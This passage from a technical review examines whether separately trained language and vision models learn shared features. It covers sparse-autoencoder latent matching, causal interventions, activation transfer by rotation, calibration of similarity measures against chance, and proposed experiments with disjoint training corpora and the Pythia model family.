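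Replacing sentences with lists of words, or with nonsense that kept the sentence structure, also reduced agreement. This doesn't favour either explanation, because such text has unusual statistics and describes nothing.

### Can other evidence separate the two?

Shang and colleagues argue that models converge on a shared reality, but they concede that separating this from the effect of shared training data is not straightforward at scale and remains an open question. They take two inputs, such as a dog and a cat, and find the direction from one to the other in each model. They then rotate one model's space to fit the other's and compute the cosine between the two directions. For individual captions and pictures, the cosine averaged 0.73 between language models and 0.31 between a language model and a vision model.

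They give three reasons to think that training data can't explain everything. The most persuasive is the comparison between text and images. A formatting habit in web text doesn't appear in photographs, so a vision model is unlikely to have learned it. The score for this comparison is lower, but still well above the near-zero score for untrained networks. However, people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so the two kinds of data can share human interests and stereotypes.

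They also cite models with very different training sets. For example, a vision model trained on a curated set of labelled pictures and one trained on captioned web images scored 0.38, so some similarity survives a change of data. But the average between vision models was 0.45, and these two also differed in size and training objective, so the effect of the data alone is unclear. Their remaining argument is that untrained networks score close to zero. That rules out architecture as the explanation, but not shared data, because untrained networks haven't learned from any data.

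### Disjoint corpora with planted falsehoods

A better experiment would control each model's training text. Researchers could build two large English corpora with no documents in common, remove near-duplicates and quotations, and alter selected facts. They would then train models with the same architecture and tokenizer on each corpus and check which latents still match.

For instance, the Danube flows into the Black Sea. Researchers could edit one or both corpora to claim that it flows into the Baltic, or delete every direct statement about where it ends. They would leave in place the indirect evidence, such as descriptions of its delta in Romania. The test is whether a latent for rivers that flow into one of these seas responds to "Danube" in both models:

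| What the two corpora state | If models learn only direct statements | If models also infer facts from other text |
|---|---|---|
| Both say the Black Sea | Both group the Danube with Black Sea rivers | Both group the Danube with Black Sea rivers |
| Both say the Baltic | Both group it with Baltic rivers | Indirect evidence pulls both towards the Black Sea |
| One says the Baltic, the other the Black Sea | The models disagree | Indirect evidence reduces the disagreement |
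| Neither says | Neither groups it with either set | Both group it with Black Sea rivers |

Nearly all existing matches are of the kind in the top row, which can't distinguish between the explanations. The bottom row is the most informative, and it extends Karkada and colleagues' experiment with the months to separately trained language models. Researchers would need hundreds of such facts, and each falsehood should appear as often as the fact it replaces, because frequent patterns are easier to learn.

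Scores from this experiment would need a ceiling and a floor. A 2026 study of speech models, *Lost but not erased*, uses pairs trained on the same language as the highest expected similarity and pairs with no overlapping training data as the lowest. For SAE latents, two models trained on the same corpus from different seeds would give the ceiling, and two untrained models would give the floor:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{s_{\text{disjoint}} - s_{\text{untrained}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{untrained}}}$$

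If similarity were 0.72 between models trained on the same corpus, 0.60 between models trained on disjoint corpora and 0.30 between untrained models, 71% of the similarity due to training would remain when the models shared no training documents. Researchers should report this share separately for simple and complex latents. They should also repeat the experiment with corpora from different genres or languages, because two collections of ordinary web pages would have similar statistics even if they shared no documents.

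The training would be affordable. Michaelov and colleagues' 18 models had between 130 and 169 million parameters and learned from about 2 billion tokens each. Interpreting a match would be harder. A latent for the brain myth might be active both in articles that repeat the myth and in articles that debunk it, so two models could have the same latent even if only one completes sentences as though the myth were true. Researchers would have to test the latent's effect on predictions as well as its activity.

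Even a positive result would have a limit, because models that learn only from text can recover facts about the world only where enough of that text reflects them. If every document in both corpora consistently placed the Danube's delta in Poland and described ships leaving it for Sweden, both models would wrongly infer that the river ends in the Baltic.

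## Do matched features do the same work in each model?

Matching latents by activity shows that two models hold the same information, but latents that are active on the same tokens can still affect their models' outputs differently. To learn how a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and measure the effect on the output. They have done this with SAEs trained on one model and with whole activations moved between models, but rarely with matched latents from separately trained language models.

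### How a perfect match can fail

Suppose two models each have a latent that is active on every token of French text, always at the same strength, so the two correlate at 1. In model A, later layers use this latent to raise the scores of French words. In model B, later layers infer the language from the previous word alone and don't use the latent. Removing the latent makes model A drift into English but doesn't change model B's predictions.

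Suvorikova and colleagues give a formula for this gap. They take latents $j$ and $k$ from two SAEs trained at the same place in one model, remove each in turn, and record how the model's output changes. Causal similarity is the cosine between the two sets of changes. If the later layers act like one fixed matrix $J$, it equals

$$s_{\text{causal}} = \rho_{jk} \times \cos\big(Jd_j,\; Jd_k\big)$$

$\rho_{jk}$ measures how much the latents are active together, and $Jd_j$ is the change in output that one unit of latent $j$ produces. If $\rho_{jk}$ is 0.9 but the cosine is 0.2, causal similarity is 0.18. Shared activity therefore limits how similar the effects can be, but doesn't guarantee any similarity. The formula also works for two models with the same tokenizer if $J$ is computed separately for each, because both outputs are then scores for the same tokens.

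A latent's effect can change with the context, because the later layers of a real model are not one fixed matrix. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a latent can make a coherent contribution without always promoting the same words. A fair comparison of matched latents therefore needs to test them in many contexts.

### Ablate, inject, swap

Researchers use three kinds of intervention:

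- Ablation subtracts the latent's contribution, $f_i(x)\,d_i$, from the activation before the later layers run. If two matched latents do the same work, removing either should change its model's output in the same way.
- Injection adds the latent's decoder direction to an activation, usually where the latent was inactive. Both models should then move towards the same concept.
- A swap replaces a latent's strength, or a whole activation, with the value from another text or another model. The output should change to fit the new value.

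Each test can mislead. Ablating a latent may have no effect because another latent carries the same information. Injection can push a model into a state that ordinary text never produces. This limits what we can conclude from the steering test by Ognev and colleagues, which moved four models towards the same concepts. Swaps use values that occur naturally, but swapping a whole activation reveals little about any single latent.

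### Testing matches within one model

The most careful ablation test of matched latents uses image models. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* pairs latents from SAEs that differ only in their seeds, removes each latent separately, and compares the resulting changes in the model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

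A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. If removing the second latent changes the output in the right direction but by only half as much, the pair just passes. The table gives the results for 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. A match is strong if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.7 for both the decoder directions and the encoder weights.

| Image model and layer | All matched pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass |
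|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, with half as many latents | 70% | 89% |

No weak match passed in any of these settings, but strong similarity did not guarantee a pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, about two in five strong matches failed.

Most failures could already be detected at the layer where the SAEs were trained. A rule that compared only what the two latents added to that layer's activations mispredicted at most 34 of the 2,560 outcomes. The rule works because both latents' contributions pass through the same later layers. Two separately trained models have different later layers, so latents that contribute the same information could still have different effects.

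In toy models, an SAE latent can match a feature's direction but stay inactive when that feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a 2026 audit of SAE features, matched latents to 22 features known in advance. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature appeared alone. A good SAE had two such latents, even though their directions matched the features almost perfectly (a cosine above 0.9999).

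Finding the same latent in several settings doesn't show what it does either. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) identified 22 latents in Gemma 2 that seemed to help with translation in four settings, which differed in the prompt language and the languages translated. Only one consistently improved translation when strengthened and consistently harmed it when removed.

### Swapping latents between languages

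*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) used swaps to test latents that several languages share. It compared languages within each of five models but did not match latents between models.

Each model solved the same school maths problems in six languages. For a problem in two languages, such as English and German, the researchers found the latents that were active in both. They replaced those latents' strengths in one language with their strengths in the other, then measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. A smaller change per swapped latent means the latents are more interchangeable between languages.

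They ran the swaps with an ordinary SAE and with one whose training also rewarded similar latent activity for the same problem across languages. The extra training made the languages' latent activity more similar at nearly every layer of every model, but it didn't consistently make the swaps less disruptive, as it should have if greater similarity meant greater interchangeability. Disruption fell at all 25 layers tested in two Qwen models, but at only 7 of 17 in Llama, which had the largest increase in similarity, and at none of 16 in Gemma.

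Gemma's ordinary SAE already shared 87–96% of its active latents between languages. Training for still more similarity made the swaps more disruptive, but this doesn't mean that the ordinary SAE's shared latents can't be exchanged. Training joint dictionaries for several models also rewards agreement, so latents that correlate more strongly may not have more similar effects.

### Plato's Key

Swapping whole activations between models has been more successful. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one language model can use another's representation of a fact. A recipient model reads "The capital of Germany is" and would normally answer "Berlin". The researchers replace its activation at "Germany" with a donor model's activation at "France", converted to the recipient's space. The transfer has worked if the recipient now answers "Paris".

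The conversion uses only a rotation $R$ and one scaling factor $s$. (The rotation may include a reflection, and it can connect spaces of different sizes.) With $z_A$ as the donor's activation and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ as the two models' average activations, the converted activation is

$$\hat{z}_B = \mu_B + s\,R\,(z_A - \mu_A)$$

For example, suppose the donor's average is $(1, 1)$ and its activation at "France" is $(3, 1)$, a difference of $(2, 0)$. If $R$ is a quarter turn and $s$ is 0.5, the difference becomes $(0, 1)$. Adding a recipient average of $(5, 5)$ gives $(5, 6)$.

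To fit the map, the researchers collected both models' activations for fewer than 5,000 facts that both could recall. They subtracted each model's average and calculated the rotation that brought the two sets of points closest together. The factor $s$ is the ratio of the two sets' overall spreads. A standard matrix calculation gives both the rotation and $s$, so the map needs no gradual training. The researchers used other facts to choose the layers, and ran the final test on subjects they had not used in either step.

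The experiments covered 20 pairings among 12 models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters from eight families. The median transfer accuracy was 41%, compared with 55% when the researchers swapped in the recipient's own activation for "France". Swaps therefore often failed even without a change of model. Accuracy with random or shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2%.

A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it can succeed only if the two models arrange their facts in nearly the same shape. More flexible maps, which can also stretch the space, seldom did better. For instance, ordinary ridge regression was significantly better in one pairing and significantly worse in 11.

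Two further results suggest that the models share one arrangement. Rotating from model A to model C through model B kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy. If A and B had shared one part of their structure and B and C another, the chain should have lost much more. Using only the 256 main directions of variation in each model, out of well over a thousand, kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. Much of what is needed to transfer these facts between models therefore lies in a small part of the space.

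The models probably learned many of the same facts from the same web pages, so the experiment can't rule out shared training data as the explanation. The rotations that Zhou and colleagues fitted between single-language models are better evidence against that explanation. They worked at every layer and worked best in the middle layers, where the English-to-French rotation found the correct translation 98% of the time.

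### Why this doesn't make latents the shared units

*Plato's Key* used no SAEs, and its success would be compatible with almost any way of dividing an activation into features. Leaving out offsets, suppose an SAE writes the donor's activation as $x = \sum_i f_i d_i$. Rotating it gives

$$Rx = \sum_i f_i\,(Rd_i)$$

If a rotation maps one model's activation space onto another's, the decoder directions of any SAE dictionary rotate with the space and the activation strengths stay the same. Two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on one model shared only 42% of their latents, yet such a rotation would carry both dictionaries into another model equally well. We therefore can't tell from the transfer which dictionary, if either, contains the model's real units.

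A rotation can make one model's SAE work on another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that SAEs trained on one copy of a model failed badly on copies trained from different seeds. After a rotation, they explained 85–99% of the variance at every internal location tested in Pythia-70m. The paper concludes that SAE dictionaries are universal up to rotation. This shows that one model's dictionary can describe another model, but a new SAE trained on the second model might still learn different latents.

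*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* also moved SAEs between models, this time of different sizes. Starting a larger model's SAE from a transferred one could halve the compute needed to train the SAE. However, features for meaning transferred noticeably differently from features for structure, which a single score for the whole space would hide.

Single directions can transfer too. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) used rotations to map vectors for individual words between language models from different families. In late layers, the rotated vectors picked out the right word from 2,500 candidates at least 96.9% of the time on average. They raised that word's log-probability about as much as the receiving model's own vectors did (17.6 against 17.3). This is closer to a test of features, but the researchers chose the words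 in advance, whereas an SAE's latents are learned in training.

A direct test would replace one latent's contribution in the recipient model with the rotated contribution of its match, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) makes a similar substitution between layers of one model and measures how much the model's predictions worsen. Researchers making the substitution between models would need to compare the result with the results of swapping in the recipient's own latent and swapping in an unrelated one.

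### The same algorithm in a different place

Feature matching can also miss computations that two models perform in the same way. Wang and colleagues compared how Mamba and transformers continue a repeated pattern, a skill called induction. For example, if a text contains "Maria Lopez" and later "Maria" again, the model should predict "Lopez" next.

Earlier research traced this skill in transformers to two attention heads, components that move information between tokens. At "Lopez", one head records that the previous token was "Maria". At the second "Maria", the other head uses that record to attend to "Lopez" and raises its score as the next token.

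Mamba has no attention heads, so Wang and colleagues searched for the equivalent parts with path patching, a form of swapping. They ran Mamba on random sequences in which one token reappeared 8 to 128 tokens later. If the sequence were "Maria Lopez … Maria", they would replace one internal value with its value for "Maria Chen … Maria", let the change spread only along chosen routes, and measure the score of "Lopez".

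Patching Mamba's running summary of the text at layer 17 lowered the correct token's score by 8.1 to 10.2 points. If the other scores stay the same, an 8-point drop divides the token's odds by about 3,000. Patching layer 20 had a weaker effect, and patching most other layers had little effect.

The researchers then traced where the information entered that summary. In "Maria Lopez said", it enters at "said", one token after the pair is complete. By then, a component that mixes neighbouring tokens has combined "Maria" with "Lopez". Patching the input at this position lowered the score by 9.1 to 16.8 points, while patching the other positions tested changed it by at most about 0.5. A transformer stores the same link at "Lopez". Mamba showed the same delay in a second task, identifying who received an object.

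Both designs therefore use the same general method, but Mamba stores the information one token later. This fits the weak universality that Chughtai and colleagues described, in which networks follow the same principles but implement them differently. Matching latents by activity can miss this kind of similarity. If each model had a latent for the stored link, the transformer's would be active on "Lopez" and Mamba's on "said", so their correlation would be close to zero.

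The comparison covers one simple skill, copying repeated patterns, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not quantify how similar the two mechanisms are. They patched parts of Mamba, not SAE latents. Copying repeated patterns helps to predict almost any text, so a shared method is weak evidence that models converge on the structure of the world.

### Similar representations, different reasoning?

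*Convergence Without Understanding* examines whether models that represent a problem similarly also solve it similarly. It tested 16 language models from eight families on 800 questions about maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared their whole activations using CKA.

The paper splits each model at the first layer where a simple classifier can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. Average similarity was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The paper concludes that models share ways of encoding their input but not ways of reasoning. But it also reports a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.274 after the split.

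The models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). This fits poorly with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which would lead us to expect the most agreement where models represent the world well. In maths, however, the models were more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). The paper suggests that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but it says this explanation still needs testing.

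Its causal test used a classifier trained to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly. Applied to another model, the classifier was right 66% of the time. The researchers then removed the directions the classifier relied on, which changed only 1.5% of answers. That figure came from five questions, the only ones all 14 models in the main group had answered correctly. On 224 questions that at least 10 models had answered correctly, removing the directions changed 5.5% of answers.

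The paper takes this as evidence that models share information about correctness without using it. But always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the classifier had found little shared information to remove. It may also have been responding to how difficult a question looked, which a model doesn't need in order to answer it. A more relevant test would change information that the answer depends on, as Cheng and colleagues did when they replaced Germany with France.

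## Does similarity grow as models scale?

Convergence is a trend, so a single pair of models can't show it. Two large models may share most of their features and still share no more than two small ones do. Showing that similarity grows requires comparing models of many sizes or abilities, using a measure that means the same thing for all of them. Most evidence of this kind comes from comparing whole activations rather than SAE features.

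### Pictures and their captions

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia. The vision model processed each picture and the language model its caption. For each item $i$, the researchers listed the $k$ = 10 items closest to it in each model, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and measured how much the lists overlapped:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

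If the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a lighthouse and the ten captions nearest to its caption have two items in common, that picture-caption pair scores 0.2. Two unrelated models would average 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting web text shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Better vision models also shared more neighbours with the language models. But the score reached only 0.16, so even the best-aligned models had fewer than two neighbours in ten in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

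The researchers made two choices that affect the trend. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. They also settled on neighbour overlap after CKA, which compares all the similarities between inputs, showed only a very weak trend. They argue that the similarity a model assigns to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to agreement about close neighbours.

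### Why bigger models score higher by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two ways in which size can raise a similarity score even if the models have nothing in common.

One is width, the number of entries $d$ in each activation. The paper proves that the chance level of CKA and similar measures grows with $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For two sets of independent random numbers, linear CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models of width 256 would score 0.2, and two of width 4,096 would score 0.8. This happens because CKA also counts each input's similarity to itself, which is high in every model. In a wide space, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the similarities between different inputs are too small to outweigh these self-similarities. Real activations are less random, so the effect is usually weaker. The chance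 level of neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width.

The other is depth. A 12-layer language model and a 12-layer vision model have 144 pairs of layers to search, while an 80-layer language model and the same vision model have 960. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 960 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces this difference but doesn't remove it.

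The paper corrects for both effects by permutation calibration:

1. Compute the score as usual, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, using the same shuffle for every layer, and repeat the whole search.
3. Do this a few hundred times and find the threshold $c$ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Rescale the real score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:

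$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\; 0\right)$$

Suppose a small language model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.44 with a threshold of 0.36. The raw score increases with size, but the calibrated score is 0.125 for both models (0.10/0.80 and 0.08/0.64).

The researchers applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models from Huh and colleagues' experiment. They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ability:

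| Measure | What has to agree | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All similarities between inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | All positions, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | Which items are the ten nearest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The paper concludes that the global trend largely disappears while the local trend remains. With a correlation of 0.45, some global trend may still exist. Within small neighbourhoods, the same items were close together across models, but the distances between them differed. The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on a shared geometry.

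Like shuffled pairings of latents, this calibration can't remove agreement that comes from overlapping training data.

### Which items are related, and how far apart are they?

Neighbour overlap differs from CKA in that it is local and ignores distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these differences by using a global measure that counts the links two models share. For each model, all 1,024 items are joined into a single tree using the 1,023 links with the smallest total length. After calibration, this overlap also generally rose with model ability. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

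They then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

$D_A$ and $D_B$ are the lengths of one link in the two models, after scaling. A smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter: a link that is 10% longer in one model keeps 91% of its credit at $\tau$ = 1 but only 39% at $\tau$ = 0.1. The tree measure kept 83.0% of its original score at $\tau$ = 1 and 34.9% at $\tau$ = 0.1, while the local measure kept 85.6% and 39.2%. The trend with ability also flattened for both measures as the test became stricter. You et al. conclude that the important distinction is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure.

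The part about distances is convincing, but the tree captures less global structure than it seems to. The shortest tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. A high correlation with neighbour overlap is therefore partly a result of how the tree is constructed.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers an explanation that involves SAEs directly. It treats an activation as a sum of a few attributes of the input. The input alone determines which attributes apply, but each model gives them its own directions and strengths. Suppose an apple has the attributes "fruit", "red" and "round", a cherry has those three and "small", and a fire engine has "red" and "vehicle". In a model that gives every attribute a strength of 1, the similarity is 3 between apple and cherry and 1 between apple and fire engine. If another model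 gives "red" a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ and leaves the rest at 1, the similarities are 4 and 2. The cherry is the apple's nearest neighbour in both models, but the ratio of similarities falls from 3 to 2.

To test this, the researchers trained TopK SAEs on vision and language models and compared inputs by their latents. Agreement between the two kinds of model was often higher with the latents than with the original activations. This supports the idea that sparse features carry much of what the models share. However, the comparison is based on how similar inputs are to each other, so it doesn't measure how many individual latents in one model have a match in the other.

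The paper also explains the effect of width differently, noting that decoder directions in wider models were closer to right angles, which means less interference between attributes. Some of the extra similarity between wide models could therefore be real. Models also agreed more about frequent words, and the paper attributes their disagreement about rare words to noise from scarce data. If so, larger models could become more similar simply because they have usually been trained on more text.

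### Agreement among millions of items

An item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 are its nearest 1%, which is a fairly broad group. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million others. The neighbour overlap between DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

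With so many candidates, each model finds closer neighbours, but they differ between the two models. For a photo of a car, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers kept $k$ at 1% of the items as the dataset grew, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

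*From Plato to Aristotle* argues that the score falls at least partly because adding items while keeping $k$ fixed makes the test stricter. Koepke and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the stricter test doesn't force the score to zero, since pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models or two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

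The growth trend also depends on the number of neighbours, $k$. With ten neighbours among a million items, better language models no longer overlapped clearly more with DINOv2, but the trend returned when $k$ covered 1% of the items. The trend also weakened for newer models. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models and checked whether the line fitted to Huh and colleagues' models predicted the scores of the strongest recent ones. On two measures of language prediction and common sense, it partly did ($R^2$ of 0.49 and 0.30). On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, $R^2$ was between −1.75 and −0.58, which means the old line predicted worse than guessing the new models' average. However, the vision models were the same as before, which may have limited how high the scores could go.

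These results concern language and vision, while SAE studies mostly compare language models with each other. Language models agree with each other in much finer detail. When six of them processed the same long captions, their rankings of the similarities within a category were almost identical, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement this high leaves little room to detect further growth by comparing whole activations. Shared training text could also explain the high scores.

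### A theorem that leaves out language models

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, make the strongest case on the other side. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a network that learns to give similar vectors to two inputs labelled as views of the same thing. A second term in its loss stops it from giving every input the same vector. Balestriero and LeCun proved that JEPAs trained separately on pictures, text or anything else learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if four conditions hold:

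- Every observation fully determines the state of the world behind it.
- The training pairs connect the same states in every kind of data.
- Training finds the best possible solution, as if data were unlimited.
- That solution is unique apart from rotation.

Language models don't meet several of these conditions. A sentence leaves out most of the scene it describes. Next-token prediction in effect pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, and the two share an author's wording and style as well as a subject. A language model can therefore lower its loss by representing writing style, which pictures don't contain.

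Its best solution is also less constrained. Stretching the activation space leaves every prediction unchanged if the output weights shrink to compensate, but it can change which items are neighbours. For example, if three items are at $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1.5)$, the second is nearest to the first. Doubling the horizontal axis moves the second to $(2, 0)$, so the third becomes nearest to the first. Training may constrain the solution more in practice than the theory guarantees, since Cheng and colleagues found that plain rotations transferred facts between language models about as well as more flexible maps.

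Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders on descriptions of web images. The JEPA trained on pairs of different descriptions of the same image. After 21.6 million samples, its neighbour overlap with DINOv2 was 0.109, while a next-token model of the same size reached 0.111 after 900 million. From this, they claim that training on good pairs takes 42 times fewer samples. The true factor could be smaller, because they did not score the next-token model at any earlier point, and the JEPA processes more text per sample. After 900 million samples, the JEPA scored 0.184, higher than the 0.154 of Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with over 600 times as many parameters.

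Another model had written most of the descriptions, and it processed the images through CLIP, a vision model trained on captions. This may explain part of the advantage, but not all of it, because the next-token model learned from the same descriptions. The experiments suggest that the training objective can matter more than scale. If so, similarity among language models grows slowly, as a by-product of their training, and may level off well short of a shared representation.

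*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) accepts the theorem as a conditional statement but argues that its uniqueness condition can fail in the case that motivates it. Suppose the world has three equally common scenes, a beach, a street and a kitchen, and each training pair shows the same scene twice. One encoder gives them the values 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and another gives them 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both encoders' values have mean 0 and variance 1, and both encoders give the two views in every pair the same value, so both are perfect solutions. But their values have a correlation of 0, and no rotation can align them.

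Pairs that also connect different but related scenes can restore uniqueness, and the theorem's general form allows such pairs. Li notes that the experiments fall outside the theorem because a caption describes only part of an image. The experiments are still evidence about which pairs work better, but they don't show that the encoders agree up to a rotation.

### No trend among 162 vision models

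*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* is closer in method to SAE matching. It describes each of 162 models with 50 dimensions, derived from the similarities between the model's representations of 22,248 pictures of objects. It matches dimensions one to one between each pair of models, subtracts a shuffled baseline, and calls a dimension universal if it reappears in many other models.

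The most universal dimension scored 0.54, compared with a typical ceiling of 0.84 for repeated runs on one model. A model's average universality had almost no correlation with its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test (−0.04 over 101 models), or with its number of parameters (0.08 over all 162). Architecture and training set size also made no significant difference.

This conflicts with another result from Huh and colleagues, that vision models which solve more tasks are more alike. Of their 78 models, 56 were fairly small networks trained on a range of realistic and artificial image sets, so the weak models differed from the strong ones in training data as well as ability. That may explain part of the disagreement. The newer study also uses exactly 50 dimensions for every model, so it would miss growth in finer features that only large models have.

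People judged that 80% of its most universal dimensions represented a kind of object, at least in part, while most of the least universal had no recognisable meaning, so the universal dimensions were not the simplest ones. Universality also rose in eight of nine models after further training to match human judgements of similarity. This is equally consistent with convergence on the structure of the world and convergence on human categories.

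### What SAE matching could add

Matched latents could show what models increasingly share as they scale, such as whether larger models gain matches for complex themes or only for commas and word fragments. A rising similarity score for whole activations doesn't show this.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba, the larger models matched better than the smaller ones. The smaller pair's score was 84% of the score for two sets of SAEs on one Pythia model, and the larger pair's was 90%. This is weak evidence that similarity grows with scale, because two sizes are too few to establish a trend and the SAEs changed along with the models.

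**Dictionary size** is the hardest thing to hold constant. A dictionary of 32,768 latents may cover most features of a small model but only the most common features of a large one. Common features match more easily, so the share of matched latents could rise even if the models became no more alike. Using larger dictionaries for larger models could have the opposite effect, because overlap often falls as dictionaries grow. Larger dictionaries also make latents more specific, as in Koepke and colleagues' test with more pictures, so two models may agree on a latent for cars but not on latents for particular makes.

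SAE quality can also vary with model size. If every SAE trains on the same number of tokens, those for the largest models may be the least fully trained. Lan and colleagues blamed short training for the poor matches between their own SAEs.

Variation between SAE training seeds can reverse the measured trend. Suppose the true share of common features rises from 60% in small models to 75% in large ones. If two SAEs learn matching latents for a common feature 80% of the time in the small models but only 60% of the time in the large ones, the measured share falls from 48% to 45%. Dividing each measured share by the matching rate for that model size recovers the real increase, but only if researchers have measured that rate at every size.

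Width and depth also affect comparisons across model sizes. Searching every layer of a deeper model gives each latent more candidate matches. SVCCA scores for decoder directions may rise with width, and SVCCA was among the measures that lost their trend after calibration.

### A fair test on one model family

Pythia would suit such a test because its models share a design and a tokenizer and were trained on the same public text. Researchers could train two copies of each of six sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using different random seeds. Comparing the two copies at each size would show whether larger models learn more similar features.

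Each copy would need at least three SAEs with different seeds, at several dictionary sizes. Some sizes should be the same for every model, and others should grow with the model's width. Researchers should compare SAEs that explain the same share of the variance, and train each one until further training no longer changes the matches. To avoid the depth effect, they should fix the layer in advance, for example halfway through each network. They should also match features on one half of the text and score the matches on the other half.

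At each size $N$, the comparison needs a floor from two untrained copies and a ceiling from two SAEs on one trained copy:

$$g(N) = \frac{s_{\text{models}}(N) - s_{\text{untrained}}(N)}{s_{\text{SAEs}}(N) - s_{\text{untrained}}(N)}$$

These invented results show why both are necessary:

| Parameters | Two trained models | Two SAEs on one model | Two untrained models | $g(N)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
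| 70 million | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 410 million | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Raw similarity rises at every step, but only because SAEs and untrained networks match better at larger sizes. A rise in $g(N)$ across most dictionary sizes would be evidence that similarity grows with scale. A rise only in small dictionaries would suggest that larger models agree more about broad categories but not about details. Researchers should calculate $g(N)$ separately for single-token latents and complex ones, since the mix of the two may change with size.

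The uncertainty should reflect the number of models, not the number of latents. The curve has only six points, even with tens of thousands of latents in each model, and one unusual training run could change its shape. Training more copies of the smaller models would show how much $g(N)$ varies by chance.

Researchers also need to separate the effect of size from the effect of ability. Pythia's developers saved each model at many stages of training, so researchers could compare small and large models that predict text equally well. If $g(N)$ depended on prediction accuracy and not on size, that would be evidence that the similarity comes from the demands of the task rather than the capacity of the network.

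All the copies would have learned from the same documents, and larger models can memorise more of them. A clear rise in similarity would therefore support the claim that similarity grows with scale, but not the claim that models arrive at shared representations independently. Training the copies on disjoint corpora would test both claims.
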